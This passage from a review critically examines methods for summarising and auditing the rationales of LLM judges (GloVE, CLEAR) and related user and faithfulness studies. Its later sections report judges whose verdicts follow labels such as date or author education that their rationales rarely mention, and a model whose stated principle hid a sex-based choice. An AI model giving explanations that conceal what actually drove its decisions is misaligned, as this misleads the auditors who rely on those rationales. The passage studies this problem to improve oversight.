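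An entailment check guards against labels that add something, like the monorail in the Austin survey, but not against labels that are too vague, because "a sensitive topic" follows from almost any concept on a harm-detection list. For this check, GloVE uses *FactReasoner* (2025), a tool made for assessing the factual accuracy of long answers. FactReasoner splits an answer into small claims and uses the logical relations between those claims and retrieved documents to determine which claims are supported. A language model has to identify those relations, so the check can wrongly approve a label.

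The last step turns the condensed graph into rules. A concept without links becomes a plain rule, such as "harmful IF instructions for violence", while one with links becomes a rule such as "harmful IF instructions for violence DESPITE a fictional setting". The program applies a rule to a new prompt by checking which of the rule's concepts the prompt contains.

Errors can enter at each stage. Suppose that false concepts affect 5% of the predictions, bad labels affect 5%, and mistakes in spotting concepts affect 10%. Then at most 20% of the predictions contain an error. This upper limit holds however the errors are related, but it equals the true figure only if no prediction contains more than one type of error. The rates also have to come from checking real cases, because a sum based on a language model's stated confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. Even a very small sum would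 show only that the steps worked as intended, not that the concepts caused the judge's verdicts.

### How well the rules predict the judges

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, a method from the paper in which Agiollo and colleagues compared word scores. GELPE uses words rather than concepts. It finds the most important words with one word-scoring method and records which of these words and word combinations occur in each text. It then fits a decision tree to the judge's verdicts rather than the reference labels, which makes it a direct attempt at high fidelity. Each path through the tree becomes a rule such as "if 'bomb' occurs and 'film' does not, predict harmful".

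With Granite Guardian as the judge, GloVE's rules gave the judge's verdict for 71% to 98% of prompts, depending on the dataset, and beat GELPE on all seven. The results for LlamaGuard are more mixed:

| Dataset | GloVE accuracy | GELPE accuracy | GloVE F1 | GELPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
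| OpenAIMod | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Accuracy here means how often the rules agree with the judge, whether or not the judge is right. F1 combines the rules' precision and recall in predicting the judge's "harmful" verdicts: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GloVE has higher accuracy than GELPE only on SafeRLHF, but its F1 is far higher on BeaverTails, OpenAIMod and XSTest.

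The three highest accuracies are the least informative. AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are collections of harmful requests, so a competent judge will label nearly everything in them harmful. If the judge labels a share a of the prompts harmful, a single rule that always answers "harmful" has an accuracy of a and an F1 of 2a / (1 + a). An accuracy of 0.93 then gives an F1 of 0.96, and 0.97 gives about 0.985. Within rounding, the results of both GloVE and GELPE fit this pattern on all three datasets. Their rules may well be more sophisticated than that, but it is impossible to tell from these figures.

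On the four mixed datasets, GloVE's rules match LlamaGuard's verdict for an average of 65% of prompts, and GELPE's rules match it for 66%. A coin toss would match 50%. Gajcin and colleagues call GloVE's policies highly faithful, which is hard to reconcile with rules that differ from LlamaGuard's verdict on about a third of these prompts.

Low F1 scores can expose a similar shortcut in the other direction. The share of all prompts that both the rules and the judge call harmful is

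F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

For GELPE on XSTest this comes to under 2%. The rules almost never predicted "harmful" correctly, and nearly all their agreement with LlamaGuard came from harmless prompts. Since the judge can have called at most another 37% of prompts harmful, always answering "harmless" would have scored at least 0.61, compared with 0.60 for GloVE.

That last comparison assumes the two methods were tested on the same prompts, which is doubtful. On OpenAIMod, applying the formula to GloVE's figures implies that LlamaGuard labelled at least 42% of the prompts harmful, even allowing for rounding. GELPE's figures imply at most 39%. Either the researchers scored the methods on different samples or the F1 scores are not comparable, so a gap of a few points between GloVE and GELPE doesn't mean much. Anyone repeating the experiment should report how often the judge gives each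 verdict and what score you would get by always predicting the same one.

### Removing the entailment check

To find out what FactReasoner contributes, Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without it. These are the rules' accuracies in predicting each judge:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, with check | Without | LlamaGuard, with check | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
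| BeaverTails | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| HarmBench | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The check seems to help overall, and in a few cases it prevents severe failures. Without it, the rules for Granite Guardian gave the wrong prediction for every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests. A few bad labels could cause this on a one-sided dataset, because rules that are wrong about what the prompts have in common will be wrong about nearly all of them.

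Accuracy rose without the check in three cases. For LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod, it rose from 0.56 to 0.73 while F1 fell from 0.60 to zero. An F1 of zero means that the rules and the judge never agreed that a prompt was harmful, so the gain came entirely from agreement on harmless prompts and is no evidence of better rules. For LlamaGuard on XSTest, F1 also rose, from 0.63 to 0.69, so the rules predicted the judge better without the check. The third case is Granite Guardian on HarmBench, although the paper's text describes a drop in fidelity on all datasets for this judge.

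It's unclear how many of these differences would recur in a second run. The full method is in both of the paper's comparisons, and its accuracy for LlamaGuard on SafeRLHF is 0.70 in one and 0.77 in the other. A change from 0.74 to 0.72 could easily be noise, but the drops on AgentHarm and SimpleSafetyTests are too large to be ordinary variation. At least one figure must also be a mistake. For Granite Guardian on HarmBench, the paper lists an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 1.00, but rules that get 7% of verdicts wrong cannot have an F1 above 0.96.

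### Altered prompts and new tasks

To test whether the rules depended on the exact wording of the prompts, Gajcin and colleagues took 100 prompts from each dataset and had an LLM add unrelated text around them, expand them, or replace words with synonyms. They left out AgentHarm and SimpleSafetyTests because the LLM often refused to paraphrase such harmful material. They also tried removing spaces, inserting punctuation, changing capitals and swapping words.

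They measured how much each alteration changed accuracy, this time against the datasets' reference labels. The rules' accuracy never fell by more than 10 points. The judges' accuracy was less stable. Adding unrelated text around the OpenAIMod prompts lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 points but raised the rules' accuracy by 4.

The researchers count this in GloVE's favour. It would be a good result for a harm detector, but it is a bad one for an explanation of Granite Guardian, because rules that describe a judge's behaviour should be wrong when the judge is wrong. The difference between the rules' accuracy and the judge's shifted by 33 points. Two sets of verdicts cannot differ in accuracy by more than the share of items on which they disagree, so if the judge and the rules were equally accurate on the original prompts, they must disagree on at least 33% of the altered ones. Inserting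 punctuation had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Granite Guardian's accuracy on OpenAIMod rose by 19 points, so at least 19 of its 100 verdicts changed, while the rules' accuracy dropped by 2 points. Reporting fidelity on the altered prompts would have shown directly whether the rules still described the judge.

The XSTest results in this experiment are suspicious. All the reported changes are exactly zero, for both judges and both sets of rules under all seven alterations. In the main comparison, GloVE's rules also have the same accuracy as LlamaGuard on XSTest, although the two disagree on 40% of the prompts. The simplest explanation is a fault in the scoring, such as reference labels in a format that the program didn't recognise. Such a fault would not affect the fidelity figures, which do not depend on reference labels.

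*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) later applied GloVE to risk assessment, to study how the perceived risks of an AI system depend on whose point of view an LLM takes. The study covered a medical diagnosis assistant, a self-driving vehicle and a fraud detector. For each system, an LLM listed nine kinds of people with a stake in it, such as surgeons, patients and nurses. A risk assessment tool then predicted the risks for each group, and GloVE produced rules to explain why a risk did or did not apply. The predictions differed between groups on 20 of 30 risks for the fraud detector, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant.

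The researchers used the rules to look for cases where two groups consider the same point but draw opposite conclusions. For example, one group's rule may have "a human reviews every decision" after IF, while another's has it after DESPITE. The program compares the wording of one group's IF clause with the other's DESPITE clause and gives the pair a high conflict score if the clauses are similar. This is a good use of the DESPITE clause, which an ordinary list of key points lacks.

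But Yadav and colleagues report no fidelity figures, so readers don't know whether the rules account for the risk verdicts. Some of the conflicts may also come from the wording of the prompts. The researchers described each group's situation in six paraphrases and kept a risk only if the tool predicted it for every paraphrase that produced any risks. If a risk turned up in all six paraphrases for surgeons but only five for nurses, the study would record a disagreement between the two groups, and GloVE would supply a reason for it.

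### Rules that predict a mistaken judge

A set of rules can pass all these tests and predict every verdict even when some of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose a judge's rubric defines a prompt as harmful only if an answer would help someone hurt people, but the judge flags every prompt about killing anything. Of 1,000 test prompts, 300 are about killing. Of these, 180 ask for help hurting people, and the other 120 are about killing fish, weeds or frozen computer programs. The remaining 700 prompts are harmless. The judge wrongly flags 120 of the 1,000 prompts, so its accuracy is 88%.

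The rule "harmful IF killing" has a fidelity of 1.0 and makes the same 120 mistakes. More generally, if A is the judge's accuracy on a two-way verdict and F the rules' fidelity, then

A + F − 1 ≤ accuracy of the rules ≤ 1 − |A − F|

When F = 1, both limits equal A, so the rules are exactly as accurate as the judge, whether that is 88% or 40%. A low fidelity doesn't determine the rules' accuracy either. If the judge is right 90% of the time and the fidelity is 0.70, the rules could be right anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time. Measuring A requires reference labels.

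In this example the rule would still help an auditor a great deal, because anyone who compares it with the rubric will notice that "killing" is not in the rubric. Summaries of this kind are most useful when, as here, the rule is specific, has high fidelity and plainly departs from the written criteria.

A vaguer label would hide the problem. Suppose the labeler groups "killing a person", "killing a fish" and "killing weeds" under "help with causing harm". A language model might accept that all three concepts entail the label, since weeds do come to harm. The rule is now "harmful IF the prompt asks for help with causing harm". To calculate fidelity, a program has to decide which prompts contain this concept. If it counts fish and weeds as well, the rule will match the judge on all 1,000 prompts. Because the rule resembles the rubric and has a fidelity of 1.0, the auditor has no reason to suspect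 120 errors.

In this case the judge and the program misread "harm" in the same way, and fidelity measures only whether they agree. Geng, Zhao and colleagues make a related criticism of explanations of graph neural networks, which are models that classify networks such as molecules. They write that rule-based explanations of these models are often tested for fidelity in terms of intermediate concepts that users cannot interpret, so the explanations can look faithful but be unreliable in practice. GloVE's concepts are in plain English, but a reader may apply them differently from the program, and the participants in GloVE's user study had trouble understanding the rules.

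An auditor can find the misreading by asking people who haven't seen the program's answers or the judge's verdicts to decide which prompts contain the concept. Most people would say that a question about killing a carp for dinner is not a request for help in hurting anyone. If their answers replaced the program's, the rule would predict "harmless" for the 120 prompts, and its fidelity would fall from 1.0 to 0.88.

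## Case studies and user studies

Yehudai and colleagues ran CLEAR on existing benchmarks, examined the key points it produced, and asked 12 practitioners for their opinion, but CLEAR has no fidelity figures like GloVE's. This kind of evidence can show that a summary is readable and that people like it. Testing whether readers can predict a judge's verdicts or catch its mistakes requires other experiments, most of which have used single rationales rather than summaries.

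### CLEAR's case studies

Yehudai and colleagues used GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and TechQA and DelucionQA, in which a model answers technical questions from retrieved documents. Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 3.3 8B and Phi-4 wrote the answers, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B judged them without reference answers. All six models came out between late 2023 and spring 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They published lists of key points for Mixtral on GSM8K and TechQA and for Phi-4 on TechQA, but none for DelucionQA.

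The paper has two sets of counts for Mixtral on GSM8K, one in the main results and one in a comparison of summarising methods. Both come from task-specific mode. The nine key points are worded identically in both sets but are shortened in this table.

| Key point | Main results | Method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No issues detected | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Errors in calculations | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Misunderstood problem | 11.8% | 7.5% |
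| Ignored or misread information | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Missing steps | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Logical errors | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Misapplied mathematical concepts | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Needless complexity or detail | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Wrong units or conversions | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Failure to check results | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the main results, 21.6% of the answers have at least one issue, and the shares of the nine key points add up to 47.3%, so each flagged answer matches about 2.2 key points on average. One mistake can match several key points, so Mixtral may have made fewer than 2.2 mistakes per flagged answer. For example, if a problem is about three boxes of 12 pencils and the model adds 3 and 12, a matcher could reasonably count that single mistake as a misunderstood problem, a misapplied concept and a logical error.

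The overlap also makes it hard to estimate how much fixing one type of error would help. If Mixtral stopped making calculation errors, the share of flagged answers would fall by at most 13.2 percentage points, and it might not fall at all if every answer with a calculation error also has another fault.

Yehudai and colleagues conclude from the main results that calculation errors are Mixtral's main weakness, and suggest training it on numerical examples or pairing it with a calculator. In the other set of counts, calculation errors are little more than half as common as in the main results, and misunderstanding the problem is the most common weakness, though only by 0.1 points. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Both sets use the same key points, so the difference must come from the answers, the critiques or the matching.

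More importantly, nobody checked whether the critiques were true. For GSM8K this would have been easy, because the benchmark supplies the correct answer to every problem. A short program could have counted the wrong answers among those the judge flagged and among the 78.4% it passed.

In general mode on TechQA, CLEAR flagged 48.1% of Mixtral's answers. Its list of key points includes two near-duplicates, one about omitted details (36.3%) and one about lack of completeness (31.2%). These add up to 67.5%, so at least 67.5 − 48.1 = 19.4% of all answers must match both, which is at least 62% of the answers under the smaller key point. Between 36.3% and 48.1% of all answers match at least one of the two. A developer using CLEAR can find the exact figure by filtering for answers that match either key point.

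The choice of summarising method also affects how common a fault appears to be. In task-specific mode, GPT-4o matched a key point about incomplete answers to 59.6% of Mixtral's TechQA answers. Llama matched a similar one to 67.8%, and IBM's older key point analysis matched one to 89.5%. The older method averaged 4.6 key points per flagged answer, compared with 2.0 for GPT-4o. It also matched "The model misses key details about the vulnerability" to 55.1% of the answers, although probably no more than half of the support questions were about a security vulnerability.

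### Comparing two systems

The TechQA lists for Mixtral and Phi-4 share no key points. Yehudai and colleagues take this as a sign that CLEAR gives feedback specific to each system. Their example is "Omission of relevant links or references", which appears only for Mixtral, at 9.2%.

But a model's answers can have a fault that its list doesn't include. The paper gives a count for one of its percentages, which implies that Mixtral answered about 314 TechQA questions, so 9.2% is about 29 answers. If Phi-4 left out a link in 12 answers, the discovery step might omit such a rare complaint or merge it into "Lacks completeness and necessary details", which is on Phi-4's list at 10.9%. In either case, the published list wouldn't show that Phi-4 had left out links.

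Key points that seem to match aren't safe to compare either. Mixtral has "Inaccurate or irrelevant information" at 8.6%, and Phi-4 has "Inaccurate or fabricated information" at 2.6%. An answer that is accurate but irrelevant counts towards the first key point and not the second, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

In CLEAR's static mode, each issue on the list would mean the same for both systems, but the case study includes no results from this mode. An auditor who already has rationales could instead draw up one list of issues from the critiques of both systems and match all the critiques to it. The sample used to create the list should contain equal numbers of critiques from each system. About 150 of Mixtral's answers had issues, compared with about 73 of Phi-4's, so Mixtral's faults would dominate a list made from an unbalanced sample.

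The total share of flagged answers is easier to compare because it depends less on how the key points divide up the complaints. It was 48.1% for Mixtral and 23.4% for Phi-4, too large a gap to be sampling noise. Yehudai and colleagues note that this agrees with other measures of quality. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Phi-4 had a rating of 1257 and Mixtral 1194, which corresponds to Phi-4 winning about 59% of the time. They also cite MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the paper lists Mixtral's MMLU score as 1194, which must be a slip because MMLU scores are percentages. Ranking two models correctly is weak evidence that a judge's critiques are sound, because a judge that flagged answers at random would do so half the time.

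### Do people find the output useful?

In CLEAR's user study, 12 AI practitioners and researchers heard a short introduction, explored the results for the three benchmarks, and filled in a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. On average, they rated CLEAR 4.25 both for saving time and for being better than their existing practices. Three-quarters of them currently inspect outputs by hand. They rated their trust in the results 3.83, the lowest average the paper reports.

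The shorter version of Yehudai and colleagues' paper, published at the AAAI conference, leaves out the trust rating. It also lists 4.33 as the rating for usefulness and 4.16 as the rating for detecting issues that participants would have overlooked, whereas the longer version lists 4.33 for overlooked issues. This discrepancy matters little in practice, because with 12 participants the difference between 4.33 and 4.16 amounts to two people choosing a rating one point higher.

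These are opinions about the tool. The researchers don't report how long anyone took, so the 4.25 for saving time is an impression. The study also had no comparison group and no task with a known solution. A stronger test would plant a fault in, say, 5% of a chatbot's answers and compare how quickly developers find it when they use CLEAR and when they read random answers instead.

The participants' comments are more informative than the averages. Some found the key points vague or couldn't tell which errors were most critical. Users also asked for severity ratings, which plain counts don't provide.

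People can also rate a judge's rationales directly. *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) did this with LLM judges of machine-written Chinese drama series. GLM-5.2 judged the scripts with no rubric, with a prose rubric, and with a structured rubric that required it to locate its evidence. Five outside reviewers then read rationales for 32 pairs of scripts that had divided an earlier human panel, without knowing which instructions had produced each rationale. They first decided whether each rationale was reasonable and whether the evidence supported it. Then they saw the panel members' five written reasons and marked the ones that the rationale covered.

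In the table, a rationale counts as reasonable, supported or covering a reason if at least three of the five reviewers said yes. Accuracy is measured on 114 other pairs, for which at least four of the five panel members preferred the same script.

| Judge's instructions | Reasonable | Evidence supports it | Panel's reasons covered | Accuracy | Median output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 17 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 25 of 160 | 55.3% | 1,223 |
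| Rubric in prose | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 59 of 160 | 55.8% | 3,166 |
| Structured rubric | 30 of 32 | 29 of 32 | 104 of 160 | 53.8% | 3,428 |

The structured rubric made the rationales far more convincing without making the verdicts more accurate. The accuracies aren't directly comparable with a coin toss, because the judge scored each script separately and Zhang and Su treated nearly equal scores as ties, which can never match the panel's choice. The verdicts were also unstable. In three runs on identical inputs, each judge made the same decision every time for only 30% to 33% of the 114 pairs.

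Reviewers may simply have preferred longer outputs with more evidence. The judge typically quoted three passages without a rubric and 16 with either rubric. The rubric has 16 quality dimensions, so the judge probably quoted one passage for each. If so, a summary of these rationales would show that nearly all of them mention almost every criterion, regardless of which criteria decided the verdict.

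The three reviewers with a professional background in drama called the structured rubric's rationales reasonable 93% of the time, compared with 77% for the other two, but five people are too few to support a general claim about experts.

The audit could not test whether rationales help readers find wrong verdicts. The panel was divided on all 32 pairs, so there was no correct verdict, and a good rationale was possible for either script. It would be more useful to repeat the audit on the 114 pairs with a clear preference and compare the ratings of rationales for right and wrong verdicts. If the ratings were equally high, reading the rationales would not help readers find the errors.

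### Can readers predict the judge?

Correctly predicting a judge's decisions is a better sign of understanding the judge than liking its explanations. Gajcin and colleagues recruited 18 people from their own organisation for GloVE's user study. One group received GloVE's rules and the other received rules from GELPE, the word-based method. Each person then predicted whether the judge would label each of 10 prompts harmful or harmless. The prompts came from XSTest, a dataset designed to identify overly cautious models.

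The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If each group had nine people, the difference is about two predictions out of 90. A study of this size would usually miss any difference smaller than roughly 20 percentage points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the margin of error on 90 predictions is about 10 points, so it isn't clear that the GloVE group did better than guessing. The study had no group without rules, so we can't tell whether either set of rules helped.

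Gajcin and colleagues say that participants struggled to comprehend the rules, but inaccuracies in the rules may also have lowered participants' scores. In the main experiments, GloVE's rules matched LlamaGuard's verdicts on 60% of XSTest prompts and Granite Guardian's on 74%. If the judge was LlamaGuard, even someone who applied the rules perfectly would have scored only about 60%.

The GloVE group was more satisfied on every measure, and the difference in perceived usefulness had a p-value of 0.04. That is weak evidence when researchers test several ratings. With five independent ratings and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 23%.

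Larger experiments suggest that rationales do help with prediction, at least if an LLM is the one predicting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two-way decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Their method has four steps:

1. The model decides one case and explains its answer.
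2. The researchers select a similar case from the same dataset, with at most two features changed, such as the patient's age and cholesterol level.
3. A second LLM predicts the model's decision on the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with what the model actually decides.

With A₀ for the accuracy of predictions without the explanation and A₁ for the accuracy with it, they define

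normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predicting models, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. The normalised gain, which is the share of errors that explanations remove, ranged from 11% to 37%. For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%.

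The models' own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a judge's own rationales may be a better source for GloVE's rules than explanations written by another LLM.

Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the new case wrong when given the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A summary of many such rationales would include avoiding active measures as a key point and would not mention sex.

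Most of the misleading explanations had less sensitive causes. When the model predicted people's income, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task. This is still a problem for an auditor, because a rubric is likely to be about those features.

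The benefit of an explanation also depends on the question asked afterwards. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, and varied them by, for instance, replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Both people and LLMs predicted a model's answers. The human study used 50 questions with seven variations each, and participants were told to predict what a "robot" would answer, whatever they believed. Explanations improved the accuracy of both people and LLMs.

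For LLMs, the average gain was about 30 points with a weaker predictor and 15 points with a stronger one, which already predicted well without the explanation. But some of this improvement may come from the predictor guessing more often when it had the explanation. The predictor first had to decide whether it could infer the model's answer, and Hong and Roth report separately how often it guessed and how often its guesses were right. On one set of questions, the weaker predictor's overall accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions.

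An explanation can also improve predictions of a model's answers by helping the reader solve the problem, without revealing anything particular to the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5-mini predicting the answers of three small open models. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Hong and Roth then gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24 points for predicting Llama and an average of 18 for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit did not depend on whose reasoning it was.

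The same is probably true of judges. A rationale that correctly identifies a missing step will help a reader predict any competent judge's verdict. The reader will learn much less from it about whether the particular judge has an unusual habit, such as favouring answers by technicians.

The experiment also suggests that condensing explanations can make them less useful. Quoting the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but when an LLM rewrote the selected evidence as one concise, fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. Key points are also short rewritten sentences, and each stands for many rationales, so they could lose even more of the detail that makes prediction possible. None of these experiments tested a rationale summary directly. Researchers could do this by giving the summary to one group and nothing to another,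 then having both predict the judge's verdicts on new items.

### Can readers catch wrong answers?

A reader who predicts a judge perfectly will also predict its mistakes, but may not recognise them as mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied whether explanations help people recognise errors. The participants were high-school graduates, who would understand the explanations but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant decided whether an LLM had correctly answered each of eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct decision.

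The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. "Rated helpful" in the table is how often participants said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | Rated helpful |
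|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than the group without explanations, and about the same number of wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which measures how well people tell them apart, was 21 points with either the full reasoning or two-sided arguments, and 6 points without explanations. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell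 right answers from wrong ones.

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The group without explanations had the highest rate, at 47.3%, while the others ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%. This contradicts the paper's statement that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the 47.3% rate in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subject matter.

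Most of these differences could also be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 decisions, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and the two-sided argument lowered it by 7. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

Helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to whether people made good decisions. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, yet they accepted more wrong answers with it than with anything else. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and made the correct decision 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time. Most judges' rationales resemble the one-sided argument because they defend a verdict the judge has given. Finding them helpful therefore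 gives an auditor little reason to assume that the verdicts are right.

If a larger study confirms the benefit of two-sided arguments, that would count in favour of GloVE's DESPITE clauses, which list considerations against a verdict. Developers could also have a judge write the best case against each of its verdicts, though this might change the verdicts.

Prior knowledge seems to have mattered more than any explanation. Participants who said they immediately knew the solution had to enter it before they saw the AI's answer. In the group without explanations, these participants decided correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The 80% is a rough figure because few participants claimed to know a solution. Still, the difference is a reason for auditors to grade a sample of items themselves before they read the judge's verdicts and rationales.

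## Experiments on whether rationales state what moved the verdict

A reader can check whether a rationale's claims about a text are true, but it takes an experiment to find out whether those claims determined the verdict. Researchers show a judge the same texts twice, changing something between showings that isn't evidence of quality, and compare the verdicts and rationales.

Swapping the labels would reverse every verdict of the judge that always prefers the answer labelled "written by a technician", and the tester would know that the rationales had left out the cause. The judge has to give the same verdict when the input is unchanged, because otherwise some reversals are noise. The tester also has to think of the cue in order to test it.

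Researchers first used this approach on models that answer questions. As *Faithful or Fabricated?* recounts, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models often rely on hidden cues without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

### Labels that judges follow but rarely mention

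In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on six judges. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt included one statement about each text, giving its date (2025 or 1950, for example), its source, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the statements.

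They report two figures. The verdict shift is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when it has one label, minus the share when it has the other. A constant preference for the first position therefore cancels out. The acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that refer explicitly to the label. These are the results for stories, where a positive shift favours the newer text or the educated author:

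| Judge | Date: shift (points) | Date: mentioned | Education: shift (points) | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A shift of 71 points means that Claude 3 Haiku picked whichever story had the 2025 label in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. None of its 200 rationales mentions the date. Qwen3 mentioned education in 26 of its 200 rationales (13%), but it picked the "educated" author both times in at least 74 pairs. Those pairs produced at least 148 rationales, of which at least 122 (82%) do not mention education.

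On the factual questions, Gemma did mention the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% and education in 76%. The date may be a fair consideration on these questions, since an explanation from 1950 could be outdated. The other four judges never mentioned the date on the same questions, although GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points.

A rationale can also mention a label that had little effect. On the factual questions, Qwen3 referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, but the verdict shift was only 3 points. Anyone who saw that count in a rationale summary would suspect a serious racial bias. The count doesn't distinguish rationales that cite the label as a reason from those that mention it and set it aside. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, used a stricter definition, counting only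 mentions of the cue as a reason for the verdict, and found none.

A label can affect verdicts even when the measured verdict shift is small. Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift in their text as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables give a difference in which opposite changes cancel. Suppose a judge picked the text labelled as the man's both before and after the labels were swapped in 20 pairs, and the text labelled as the woman's both times in another 20. The shift would be zero even though 40 verdicts had changed. The paper concludes that judges are insensitive to gender labels from shifts of between −6 and 4 points, but these shifts only support the narrower conclusion that judges don't consistently favour one gender.

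The prompt may have encouraged the judge to leave things out of its rationales. It required a brief explanation after the verdict, and for the factual questions it included an instruction to consider correctness and clarity. A judge that follows this instruction will write about correctness and clarity whatever decided the verdict. Longer rationales might mention more. But many real judges get similar instructions, and developers summarise the short rationales they produce.

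### Why more rationales do not reveal an omitted factor

Summarising many rationales can compensate for some of their flaws. If a judge randomly leaves out each of its reasons half the time, every reason appears half as often as it should, but the summary still includes all the common ones in the right order of frequency.

An omission that happens every time is different. Let s be the share of verdicts that a factor decided, and m the share of the rationales for those verdicts that mention it. Leaving aside mentions in other rationales,

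expected prevalence = s × m

and the summary understates the factor's influence by

s − s × m = s × (1 − m)

The number of rationales does not appear in either formula. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of s × m, which is the wrong quantity. If a label determines 30% of verdicts and no rationale mentions it, its prevalence is zero whether the sample has 200 rationales or 2 million.

Rare mentions can be nearly as misleading as none. If the label influences 30% of verdicts but only 5% of the rationales for those verdicts mention it, its prevalence is 1.5%, a twentieth of its real influence. A run of 20,000 would contain about 300 such rationales, enough for a patient reader to find. But CLEAR's LLM-based method writes its list from at most 150 critiques, and only about two of those would mention the label.

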